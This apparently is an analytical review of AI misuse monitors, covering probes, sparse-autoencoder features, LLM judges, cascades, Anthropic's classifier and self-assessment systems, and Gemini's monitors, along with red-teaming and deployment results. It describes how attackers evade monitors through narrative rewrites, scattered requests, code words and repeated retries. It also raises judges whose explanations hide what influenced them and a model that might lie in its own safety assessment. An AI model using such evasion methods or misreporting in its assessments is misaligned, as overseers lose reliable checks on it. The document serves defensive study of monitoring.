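A feature's contribution to the score is f_i (w · d_i), which can be small even when the feature's value, f_i, is large. Suppose a malware feature has a value of 10 and a w · d_i of 0.01, while a punctuation feature has a value of 1 and a w · d_i of 2. The malware feature adds 0.1 to the score, and the punctuation feature adds 2. A list ranked by value would put malware first, although punctuation contributed 20 times as much.

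The last term, w · r, is the part of the score that no feature explains. It could be large if Rahman is right that the SAE discards safety-related directions. The probe would then rely partly on information that InterpGuard's explanations can't show.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three claims about a feature: that it predicts a property, that adjusting it changes the model's behavior, and that it is part of how the model reaches its own decision. Each claim needs a different test, and InterpGuard's figure concerns only the first. To test whether a concept caused a flag, a developer could subtract the concept's direction from the activations and see whether the probe still flags the prompt.

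### Whether the names are right

All of these explanations depend on the features' names. Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers sort some of the features of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, then used a classifier trained on their choices to sort the rest. Each researcher spent about two hours inspecting features and pairs of features. By this method, the automatic descriptions fit only 45% to 51% of the features. Another 43% to 46% fired on passages with no pattern the experts could see, so a better description would not have helped.

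Automatic scores often failed to identify these patternless features. In a reference set of 233 features, a method that used only such scores classified 58% of the patternless ones as well explained, while the experts' sessions correctly identified between 67% and 87% of them. These percentages are rough because the classifiers' labels agreed poorly with the reference set, and the reference labels are not fully reliable either, since one of the paper's authors decided them after consulting Claude Opus 4.8.

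If a monitor has only a few features, the quality of those features matters, not the quality of the average feature. The experts took less than a minute per feature to judge whether a description fit, so a person could check a 20-feature monitor in about 20 minutes. At the same speed, the 1,000-feature classifier that Tillman and Mossing built for GPT-4o would take around 14 hours. It seems best to read the example passages before the description, because the one expert who read the descriptions first later reversed three verdicts.

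Averaging over all features can also make an SAE look more readable than it is in use. Smith and colleagues point out that the features that fire most often are frequently the hardest to interpret. Suppose 100 of 10,000 features are unreadable and each fires on 20% of tokens, and the other 9,900 each fire on 0.1%. Then 99% of the features are readable, but about two-thirds of those active on a typical token are not. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it fires.

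An accurate description of one feature may also fit many others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes this problem from wrong descriptions. Because of it, a developer who tries to make a correction by removing a feature called "chemistry instructions" may leave several others that fit the same name. The paper also cites evidence that automatic methods give similar scores to features from trained models and from models with random weights, so a high score alone doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

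Features can also be useful without having helpful descriptions. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, looked for features that changed when a harmful request was placed inside a jailbreak, and adjusted those features while the model was running to make it resist jailbreaks. On all four models they tested, this worked better than a similar adjustment of raw activations. Yet the top features for Llama-3.1-8B had descriptions such as web links, health-conscious drinks and Java code. A feature described as musicians made more sense once the researchers read the passages that activated it, many of which mentioned danger or harm.

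All the top 25 features became weaker when the jailbreak was present, and only six fired on the jailbreak prompts used for training. An explanation that lists only the active features would omit the other 19. Assogba and colleagues conclude that explaining behavior through individual features "remains quite challenging", and they often needed tens to hundreds of features for a strong effect.

### Reasons written by a judge

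An LLM judge can avoid the naming problem by writing its reason in ordinary sentences. Most guard models return only a label, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). Developers of guard models that do give reasons have generally not tested whether those reasons reflect the decision.

Experiments on models that judge answer quality suggest that their explanations often leave out what influenced their choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers and explain the choice. They gave one answer a false date of 1950 and the other a false date of 2025, then swapped the dates. On factual questions, the swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points toward the answer dated 2025, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's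 choices moved by 71 points, also without a mention. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations on factual questions, but its choices still moved by 32 points.

These models are older and were comparing answers rather than looking for harm, so the effect sizes may not carry over to input monitors. The experiment still shows that reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to find faulty cues, because none of GPT-4o's explanations gave any sign that dates mattered.

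A guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict may also have already decided. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small Llama model to give verdicts with and without written reasoning. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na regenerated the reasoning for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed in only about 5% of cases. That alone is weak evidence, since sound reasoning should also reach the same answer each time. But a probe trained on the activations at the moment of the verdict gave nearly the same result when applied near the start of the reasoning, which suggests that the model wrote much of the reasoning after it had in effect decided.

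Larger judges may depend more on their reasoning. In the *LPG* experiment, for example, reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model better at changing its verdict when a rule was removed from the policy. Reasoning may matter more for applying an unfamiliar policy than for recognizing familiar kinds of harm.

A guard's stated reason sometimes contradicts its verdict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found guards that described a harmful intent and then labelled the text safe, and others that gave reasons to allow a text and then labelled it unsafe. A second model can look for these contradictions and send them to a person. This is useful because the guards studied were less accurate on inputs where their reasoning was less consistent with the policy and the verdict.

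A label and its explanation can agree and both be wrong. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a test in which an evaluator tries to recover the label from the explanation, and includes an example whose explanation supports the wrong label. A reviewer who read only that explanation would probably have approved the mistake.

Requiring a judge to give evidence first can make its reasons easier to check. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) evaluates a procedure in which the judge quotes passages for each criterion and then must base its score only on those notes. A reviewer can confirm that the quoted passages exist and delete them to see whether the verdict changes. If the judge's stated reason for flagging the student's prompt is that the article lists the attackers' commands, the reviewer can remove the commands and run the judge again. If it still flags the prompt, the stated reason was at best incomplete,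 and an extra instruction to allow such commands in news articles may not fix the problem.

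## Two-stage systems and resistance to deliberate attack

A cascade pairs a probe, which takes little compute, with a larger, more accurate classifier or judge. The probe might give the student's question about ransomware a high score, and the larger model could then clear it with only a short delay.

A cascade also gives attackers a new target, the probe. If a harmful prompt gets a low score from the probe, the larger model never processes it, so good results on ordinary prompts can make a cascade look safer than it is.

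### What a cascade costs

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as

C = C₁ + f C₂

Here C₁ is the compute the first stage uses, C₂ is the compute the second uses, and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage escalates to the second.

The second stage in the study was a classifier as large as the guarded model, so C₂ is 100% of that model's computation. If the moving-average probe uses 0.1%, an illustrative figure, and escalates 5% of prompts, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%, about a twentieth of the computation needed to run the large classifier on every prompt.

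Cunningham and colleagues cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance, using either the moving-average probe or the single retrained layer as the first stage. By the formula, a tenfold reduction lets the probe escalate up to 9.9% of prompts, but the retrained layer only 5.75%, because the layer uses 4.25% of the large classifier's compute. The layer was generally the better first stage, but the probe did better when total compute was limited to less than 5%, because the layer left almost none for the large classifier.

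### What a cascade does to errors

In the simplest cascade, the system flags a prompt only if both stages do. In the earlier example of a million prompts, 100 are harmful. A large classifier that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 0.1% of harmless ones would, on its own, catch 90 harmful prompts and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Now suppose a probe screens the prompts first and escalates 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

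If the two monitors' errors are independent, the cascade catches about 86 harmful prompts and raises about 50 false alarms. Its precision is 63%, compared with 8% for the classifier alone. If the probe instead escalates every harmless prompt that the classifier would wrongly flag, all 1,000 false alarms remain. A real cascade should fall between these cases, because some harmless prompts will trigger any monitor.

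Some of the cascades in the 2025 study did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this may be because the first stage removed many would-be false alarms and few real attacks. They warn that the improvement may disappear if attackers can find prompts that reliably get past the first stage.

They also suggest letting the first stage flag clearly harmful prompts itself and escalate only the uncertain ones, or counting its score toward the final decision. Google DeepMind has since tested the first idea, and Anthropic has built a system around the second.

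### Google DeepMind's probe and judge

Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes, and one that scores above the upper threshold gets flagged. Only prompts in between go to a Gemini judge.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers sort prompts by probe score and start with the judge deciding every case. They then calculate how the total error changes if the k prompts with the lowest scores pass without going to the judge:

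L(k) = Σ (error if passed − error if judged), summed over those k prompts

A similar sum covers the prompts with the highest scores. Either sum can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where the judge is wrong. The two ends of the score range don't affect each other, so the researchers can work out each threshold separately.

The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge sent it about 8% of cases and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash a random 8% of cases would have given an error of about 2.59%, hardly better than the probe's 2.64% and worse than Flash's 2.04%. The cascade did better because the probe's mistakes were concentrated among prompts with middling scores, which the cascade sent to Flash.

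The published figures, 8% of prompts sent to Flash and one-fiftieth of the cost of sending them all, are not quite consistent. If all prompts cost the same to judge, sending 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. An appendix puts the share at about 3%, which would reduce the cost to about one thirty-third. The one-fiftieth figure could still be right if the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average.

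The saving is also much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Most cascades have overlapping error bars, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best cascade from a curve plotted on test data. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one setting.

An operator with a fixed budget could switch randomly between two pairs of thresholds to get an average cost between those of the two pairs. Kramár and colleagues advise against this for misuse monitors, because an attacker could resend the same prompt until it happened to get through.

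### Anthropic's exchange classifier

Anthropic's January 2026 paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems. The oldest design uses separate input and output classifiers, like Anthropic's 2025 system, and is vulnerable to scattered requests and code words.

Such tricks make the model less useful to the attacker, because it answers less accurately when it has to work through a disguise. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on the GPQA Diamond science test. One of these attacks lowered its accuracy to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. This large difference suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

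Anthropic's second system replaces the pair with one exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then rescores the conversation after each batch of tokens in the reply. A scattered request often becomes detectable during the reply, because the model puts the pieces together there. The researchers used their existing input classifier for this without any special training. It used 50% more compute than the pair, since a larger model had to process the replies.

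To reduce that cost, the third system puts a smaller exchange classifier in front. The smaller one costs about a third as much as the larger one and escalates about 10% of traffic. In units of the larger classifier's cost, the total is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, so any further reduction had to come mainly from that stage. Anthropic therefore replaced it with a probe.

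### Training a probe on unfinished text

The probe has to score a conversation while the model is still writing, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same chemistry question and only one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared opening toward 50%, even though nothing in it is harmful.

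Anthropic made two changes to the training. First, it averages the raw scores over the sliding window described earlier, which covers M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ (w · h_j + b), summed over the M tokens ending at t

Here h_j joins the activations from all layers at token j, and M is 16. Larger and smaller windows both did worse.

Second, it gives each window a weight that grows with its score:

Loss = Σ a_t ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), where a_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_j exp(z̄_j / τ)

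Here y is the label, ℓ is the usual logistic regression error, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Anthropic set τ to 1.

Suppose a conversation has 100 windows, of which 99 score −4 and one scores +3. The high-scoring window gets 92% of the weight.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with score-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.98 | 0.38 |
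| Harmless | 0.05 | 2.80 |

With equal weights, training would penalize the probe for giving low scores to the harmless parts of a harmful conversation and add almost no penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless one. The score-based weights reduce the first penalty and increase the second, which suits a system in which one flag is enough to stop a reply.

Each change improved the probe, and the two together worked best. They also beat the training rule from Anthropic's 2025 output classifier, a rule that gradually shifts to the highest score so far. In use, the probe replaces the sliding window with a moving average so that the software stores only one number between tokens.

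### Why the pair beats either part

Anthropic combined monitors by averaging their raw scores. A probe combined with the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped clearly more recorded attacks than either did alone. Combining that classifier with a smaller text classifier helped much less, although the smaller classifier takes far more compute to run than a probe.

The likely reason is that the probe and the text classifier make less similar mistakes. If the scores of two monitors vary by the same amount s around their averages and have a correlation of ρ, the average of the two scores varies by

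s √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Suppose harmful prompts score, on average, two standard deviations above the threshold on each monitor, and the scores follow a normal distribution. Each monitor alone misses 2.3% of them. Averaging the two scores lowers the miss rate to 2.0% if their correlation ρ is 0.9, and to 1.0% if ρ is 0.5.

On the recorded attacks, the scores of the probe and the text classifier were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, as this explanation predicts. The researchers chose the weights for each pair by minimizing successful attacks on the test set, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. This probably didn't matter much for the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights did almost as well.

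### The final system

The fourth system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange and escalates those above a threshold to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final score for an escalated exchange is

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

A probe score of +2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to −0.25, so the classifier's low score outweighs the probe's high one. But the probe still has slightly more than half the weight, so an attack that lowers its score from +2 to −2 lowers the final score by 2.2 points, even if the exchange still reaches the classifier.

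From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

The system used 3.5% as much computation as the original pair of classifiers, which matches the result from the compute formula. The cascade of two text classifiers used 27.8% as much as the pair, which implies that running its larger classifier on all traffic would use about 64% as much. Running a classifier of that size on 5.5% of traffic would therefore use 0.055 × 64% ≈ 3.5%, and the probe adds almost nothing. Anthropic's blog post about the system, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

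The blog post also reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% published for the 2025 system. The paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The exchange classifier refused 0.038%, and the cascade of two text classifiers refused 0.036%. The final system's clear advantage is that it uses much less compute at a similar refusal rate.

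### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack all four systems, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The red-teamers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

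| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that got all eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

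The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one serious attack took 30 hours to develop. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes this system as the most robust of the four.

The evidence for that ranking is weak, because the counts are so small. The oldest and newest systems had 14 serious vulnerabilities between them in 893,000 queries, and the newest received a share s = 0.222 of those queries. If both were equally easy to break per query, the chance of finding one or none in the newest would be

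(1 − s)¹⁴ + 14 s (1 − s)¹³ ≈ 0.15

A difference this large would therefore occur by chance alone about 15% of the time. By the same method, an advantage as large as the exchange classifier's over the old pair would occur by chance about 25% of the time.

The evidence of better resistance is stronger when the three newer systems are taken together. They had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 4% of the time. These calculations treat every discovery as independent, so chance becomes a more likely explanation if one person's trick led to several of them.

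The tests also differed in which model the classifiers guarded. A more capable model may be better at following an attacker's complicated instructions or better at refusing them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* argues that the model matters little because earlier work found that the classifiers provide most of the protection.

For the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers the old questions with their grading rubrics, which should have helped them. It raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and lowered it for attacks that answered fewer questions, so red-teamers may have had less reason to report partial successes. They also no longer had to spend credits on queries. If they sent more casual queries as a result, the number of vulnerabilities per query would fall even if the system were no safer.

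A bounty program also can't show that no universal jailbreak exists. No participant found one for the cascade of two text classifiers, but expert red-teamers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through, however good the classifiers were.

### The same design on a newer model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a similar cascade against cyberattacks, in which a probe screens all traffic and a trained classifier helps judge the suspicious cases. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges and on attacks written by automated red-teamers, emphasizing long tasks that the model carries out by itself.

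The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. This detection rate is high, but the requests in this benchmark are undisguised. The flag also came after 27 turns on average, when the model had already done some of the work.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around these safeguards. In June 2026, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models could do the same and that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

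The 99% figure applies only to an attack Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model fully robust to jailbreaks. It had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, and it later reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

Researchers and companies can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch and Anthropic denied that it was a real one. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, which would be based on how much the attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the technique works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A count of vulnerabilities, like the one in the table, roughly measures how many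 tasks a technique works for but none of the other factors.

### Automated attacks on Gemini's monitors

Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool than the model, because manipulating a model's internal representations is harder than tricking it into a bad answer. Its red-teaming doesn't test this claim directly, since the attackers faced the probe and the classifier together. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* cites work by Bailey and colleagues reporting that attackers with enough access to a model have evaded monitors that read its activations.

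Kramár and colleagues tested individual monitors on publicly known jailbreaks and on harmful cybersecurity requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as narratives containing the same request. Rewriting can remove the harm along with the obvious signs of it, so they counted a rewrite as an attack only if the reply to it was at least as harmful as the reply a model without safety training gave to the original request. The table shows the share of attacks each monitor missed.

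| Monitor | Plain requests | Known jailbreaks | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash judge | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro judge | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge | 11.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |

The selected probe and the Flash judge missed the same share of plain requests, but the probe missed twice as many rewritten ones. With 431 test prompts, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks, possibly because many of them contain odd text that makes them easier to recognize. An operator who tested only on known jailbreaks would have picked the probe, which was the wrong monitor for resisting new attacks.

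Not all probes have this weakness, since the AlphaEvolve design missed fewer rewritten attacks than the Pro judge did. The plain moving-average probe missed only 14%, but mostly because it flags so much. It also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations that resembled gradual attacks.

These attacks were fairly simple. The researchers first built a system that gave the attacking model ten turns and told it after each one whether it had succeeded. Ten independent first attempts worked better, so they dropped the feedback.

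Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. If every request had the same 26% chance, an attacker making ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the earlier formula for repeated checks. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others. Still, a monitor that stops about three-quarters of single attempts gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. An operator can respond by restricting accounts that are flagged many times.

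Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor. They do not report how the cascade performed on the rewritten prompts alone. Flash could have caught some of the attacks the probe missed, but only those the probe scored between the two thresholds.

### No comparable test of a feature monitor

No published study seems to have red-teamed a complete feature monitor in this way. Bricken and colleagues' test with academic formatting comes closest, but they were checking a single cue they had already found, not searching freely for ways past the classifier.

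Monitors that rely on SAE features may be vulnerable to deliberate attack. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines whether someone could alter an input so that an SAE's features misrepresent it. A later paper summarizes the result as showing that small changes to the input can manipulate features.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) reports a more encouraging experiment, though the experiment did not use a monitor. Saiyed and colleagues replaced a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them, then let the model continue as usual. They tested six open models against two automated attacks, both with full access to the model. The median success rate fell from 55% to 19% for one attack and from 19% to 10% for the other.

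In this setup, the SAE changes how the model computes its answer, and nothing scores the prompt for harm. So an operator can't tell from the result whether an attacker could keep the features of a harmful request from firing.

The effect also depended on how much the SAE discarded. On Gemma 2 9B, attacks developed against the ordinary model succeeded 21.2% of the time when about 310 features were active per token, and 0.9% when about 11 were. A reconstruction from so few features probably loses much of the detail an attack depends on, but it could also lose the weak signals of harm that a feature monitor needs.

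## What monitors in use have caught and missed

Companies publish far less about monitors in use than about monitors in tests. Researchers can count a monitor's misses on a labeled test set, but nobody knows how many harmful requests a monitor in a product has missed. Most public evidence consists of cases that a company noticed and chose to describe, often without naming the monitor that found them.

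All four designs run in products. Anthropic describes the real-time checks on Claude as a set of prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models, so they include both LLM judges and text classifiers. Anthropic calls both "classifiers", so when it says a classifier flagged something, readers can't tell which design it means. Google uses probes in public versions of Gemini, according to Kramár and colleagues. A probe also screens Claude Fable 5's traffic for cyberattacks. The best-documented feature monitor in a product looks for personal data, not harmful requests.

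### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, worked with Goodfire, an interpretability company, to build a filter to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to Rakuten's AI agents before any further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* calls the filter the first known business use of SAEs to guard a language model.

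The filter runs a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the one that answers users. An SAE with 32,768 features reads the second model's activations at layer 12, and a classifier predicts whether each token belongs to one of the four kinds of personal data. Goodfire trained all the classifiers on synthetic messages to protect customers' privacy, then tested them on real ones.

The feature classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Goodfire compared it with a similar tree-based classifier trained on raw activations, with attention probes, and with DeBERTa, a small text model fine-tuned for the task. The main measure was recall, because Rakuten considered missing personal data a worse mistake than raising a false alarm.

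The feature classifier beat all the other probes, and its recall held up much better on real messages than the raw-activation classifier's. DeBERTa, an ordinary text classifier much smaller than the model the feature classifier needed, did equally well when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of a name or address, and better when covering half of it was enough.

Features performed worse than raw activations in most earlier studies, and Goodfire offers several possible reasons why its result differed. The classifier judged single tokens, so it needed no pooling rule. The SAE was relatively small, which may have kept it from splitting concepts across features. Many messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. The features had no advantage on English-only data, which makes the language explanation fairly plausible, though Goodfire used different SAEs for that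 comparison.

The filter performed about as well as two LLM judges, and cost 10 times less than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times less than Claude Opus 4.1. Both judges are 2025 models, so the ratios may be different today.

Goodfire also prompted Llama 3.1 8B itself to find personal data, and it had an F1 of 51%, against 96% for the feature classifier reading the same model's activations. Goodfire takes this as a sign that activations contain information that prompting doesn't bring out. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples, and DeBERTa also did well after training on text alone, so much of the gap probably comes from training.

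Goodfire argues that a company already running the second model can add a probe for another category at almost no cost, while DeBERTa would need more fine-tuning. That argument also applies to probes on raw activations. Goodfire also says the features behind the filter's decisions are very interpretable, but it doesn't report those results.

Personal data is easier to detect than harmful intent. An email address has a recognizable form, people mostly agree on what counts as one, and the evidence is in a few neighboring tokens. Whether a question about a pathogen is harmful can depend on who is asking and why. Rakuten's customers also have little reason to disguise their phone numbers, whereas someone seeking help with a weapon will try to evade the monitor. The filter shows that a company can run an SAE in a product at a reasonable cost, but it is weak evidence that features would catch jailbreaks.

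### Probes and classifiers in Gemini and Claude

Kramár and colleagues' figures for Gemini come from prepared test sets, and Google doesn't seem to have published what its probes have flagged in use. Anthropic has published a little more, but its figures from the background trial of its probe-and-classifier cascade and from Fable 5's browser-hacking test aren't counts of real attacks caught.

Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic says it found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators, but it does not say how many the probes found. It then expanded its probes to cover behavior that the study had linked to high-risk accounts.

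False alarms are easier for outsiders to see, because Fable 5 switches to a weaker model when its safeguards flag a request. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch at launch. Anthropic soon fixed that case. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the model switch on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These results reflect the strict policy at launch as well as mistakes by the monitors.

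Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed an eleven-month monitoring failure that was unrelated to the monitors' accuracy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no flags to review.

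Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but the review could not have found misuse in transcripts that Sonnet 5 failed to mark. Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

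Anthropic learned of a second incident on the same platforms from an outside tip rather than from a monitor. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

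The clearest public report of real misuse found by a particular monitor concerns a variation on the LLM judge. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has Claude judge each conversation right after replying. Software adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation, and Claude returns a compact assessment. It gives:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm
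- a priority score for human review
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation

The method resembles a suffix probe, except that the model writes a verdict instead of having a probe read its activations. It reuses the computation already done on the conversation, so only the instruction and the assessment require new computation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the work, reports that the method adds under 2% more computation on real traffic. Users don't see the assessment, and the software leaves it out of the rest of the conversation.

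Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. First, Claude learned to imitate assessments written by Mythos Preview, which had access to the full safety rules. This stage trained Claude to predict only the assessments, so that it would not learn to imitate the harmful conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format, correctly identifying violations, categories, subcategories and refusals, and giving a priority score close to Mythos Preview's.

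On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another monitor, so they don't count harm that both missed. If the stronger classifier caught 90% of harmful conversations and self-assessment caught none of the other 10%, self-assessment's real detection rate would be about 70%. Some of the false positives could also be real harm that the stronger classifier missed.

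凤凰网 reports a test of four model sizes in which recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, at the same false positive rate. The 96% is higher than Fable 5's 78%, so the two tests presumably used different data. In another experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall on the missing category barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. A narrow probe probably couldn't do this, because it learns its category from examples.

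Anthropic groups self-assessment flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. It doesn't use the flags to block users, for which a 1% false positive rate would be far too high. Requiring several flags filters out many false positives. A harmless account with ten conversations a day has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, but only a 0.4% chance of two or more if the errors are independent. Errors can be correlated in practice, so a biology lab that asks similar questions all day could collect many false flags.

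### What self-assessment found

Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June 2026 that other methods had not identified. The two largest cases in 凤凰网's article are:

- **Child abuse.** A single customer using Claude through its programming interface accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic gave the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.
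- **Investment scams.** In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group that used Claude Code, its programming agent, to write scripts for large-scale scams. Scammers of this kind first win a victim's trust, often through a fake romance, and then persuade the victim to invest.

The first case suggests that self-assessment worked well and that the earlier monitors did not. A customer can send 100,000 abusive requests only if nobody stops the account for a long time, or if the requests arrive very quickly. The article doesn't say how long the activity lasted or how many requests Claude refused.

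Self-assessment also found attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train other models, attempts to plant instructions in text that Claude reads, and agents that took actions their users had not authorized. Anthropic has used these findings to improve its other classifiers.

Operators can adjust the instruction for legitimate security work. If the instruction lists the systems a tester may attack, Claude lets attacks on those systems pass and still flags attacks on others. The list provides some of the information about authorization that a monitor usually can't get from a prompt.

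### Can a deceived model judge itself?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that if a jailbreak has persuaded Claude to help with an attack, the same model must then judge from the same misleading text whether the conversation was harmful. A small separate classifier may understand less, but the jailbreak was not written to persuade it.

The objection is weaker than it appears because answering a request and recognizing it as harmful are different tasks. Models sometimes comply with requests that they would correctly classify as harmful if asked directly. The model also assesses the conversation after replying, so it can use its own answer as evidence. Anthropic trained Claude specifically to flag such conversations. A user who can't tell whether a conversation was flagged can't easily learn which wording avoids a flag.

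Still, self-assessment did poorly when used to block messages in real time. In Anthropic's tests it lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still did. 凤凰网 attributes this to attackers being able to see which message triggered the block and try another wording. The figures don't show how much of the failure came from that feedback and how much from Claude believing the attacker's story.

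Most misuse probably involves no elaborate deception, so the rate could be much lower than the 78% average in conversations where a jailbreak succeeded. An attacker who knows about the method could also write text meant to mislead the later assessment, such as a false claim that the target is on the approved list.

Self-assessment would have two other weaknesses even if no user deceived Claude. Claude learned from a stronger model's assessments, so it may share that model's blind spots. A future model that deliberately misled its users could also lie in its assessment. O'Shei expects companies to use self-assessment together with independent controls, which seems right. The child abuse case supports adding self-assessment to other monitors but gives no reason to remove them.

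### Campaigns that lasted for weeks

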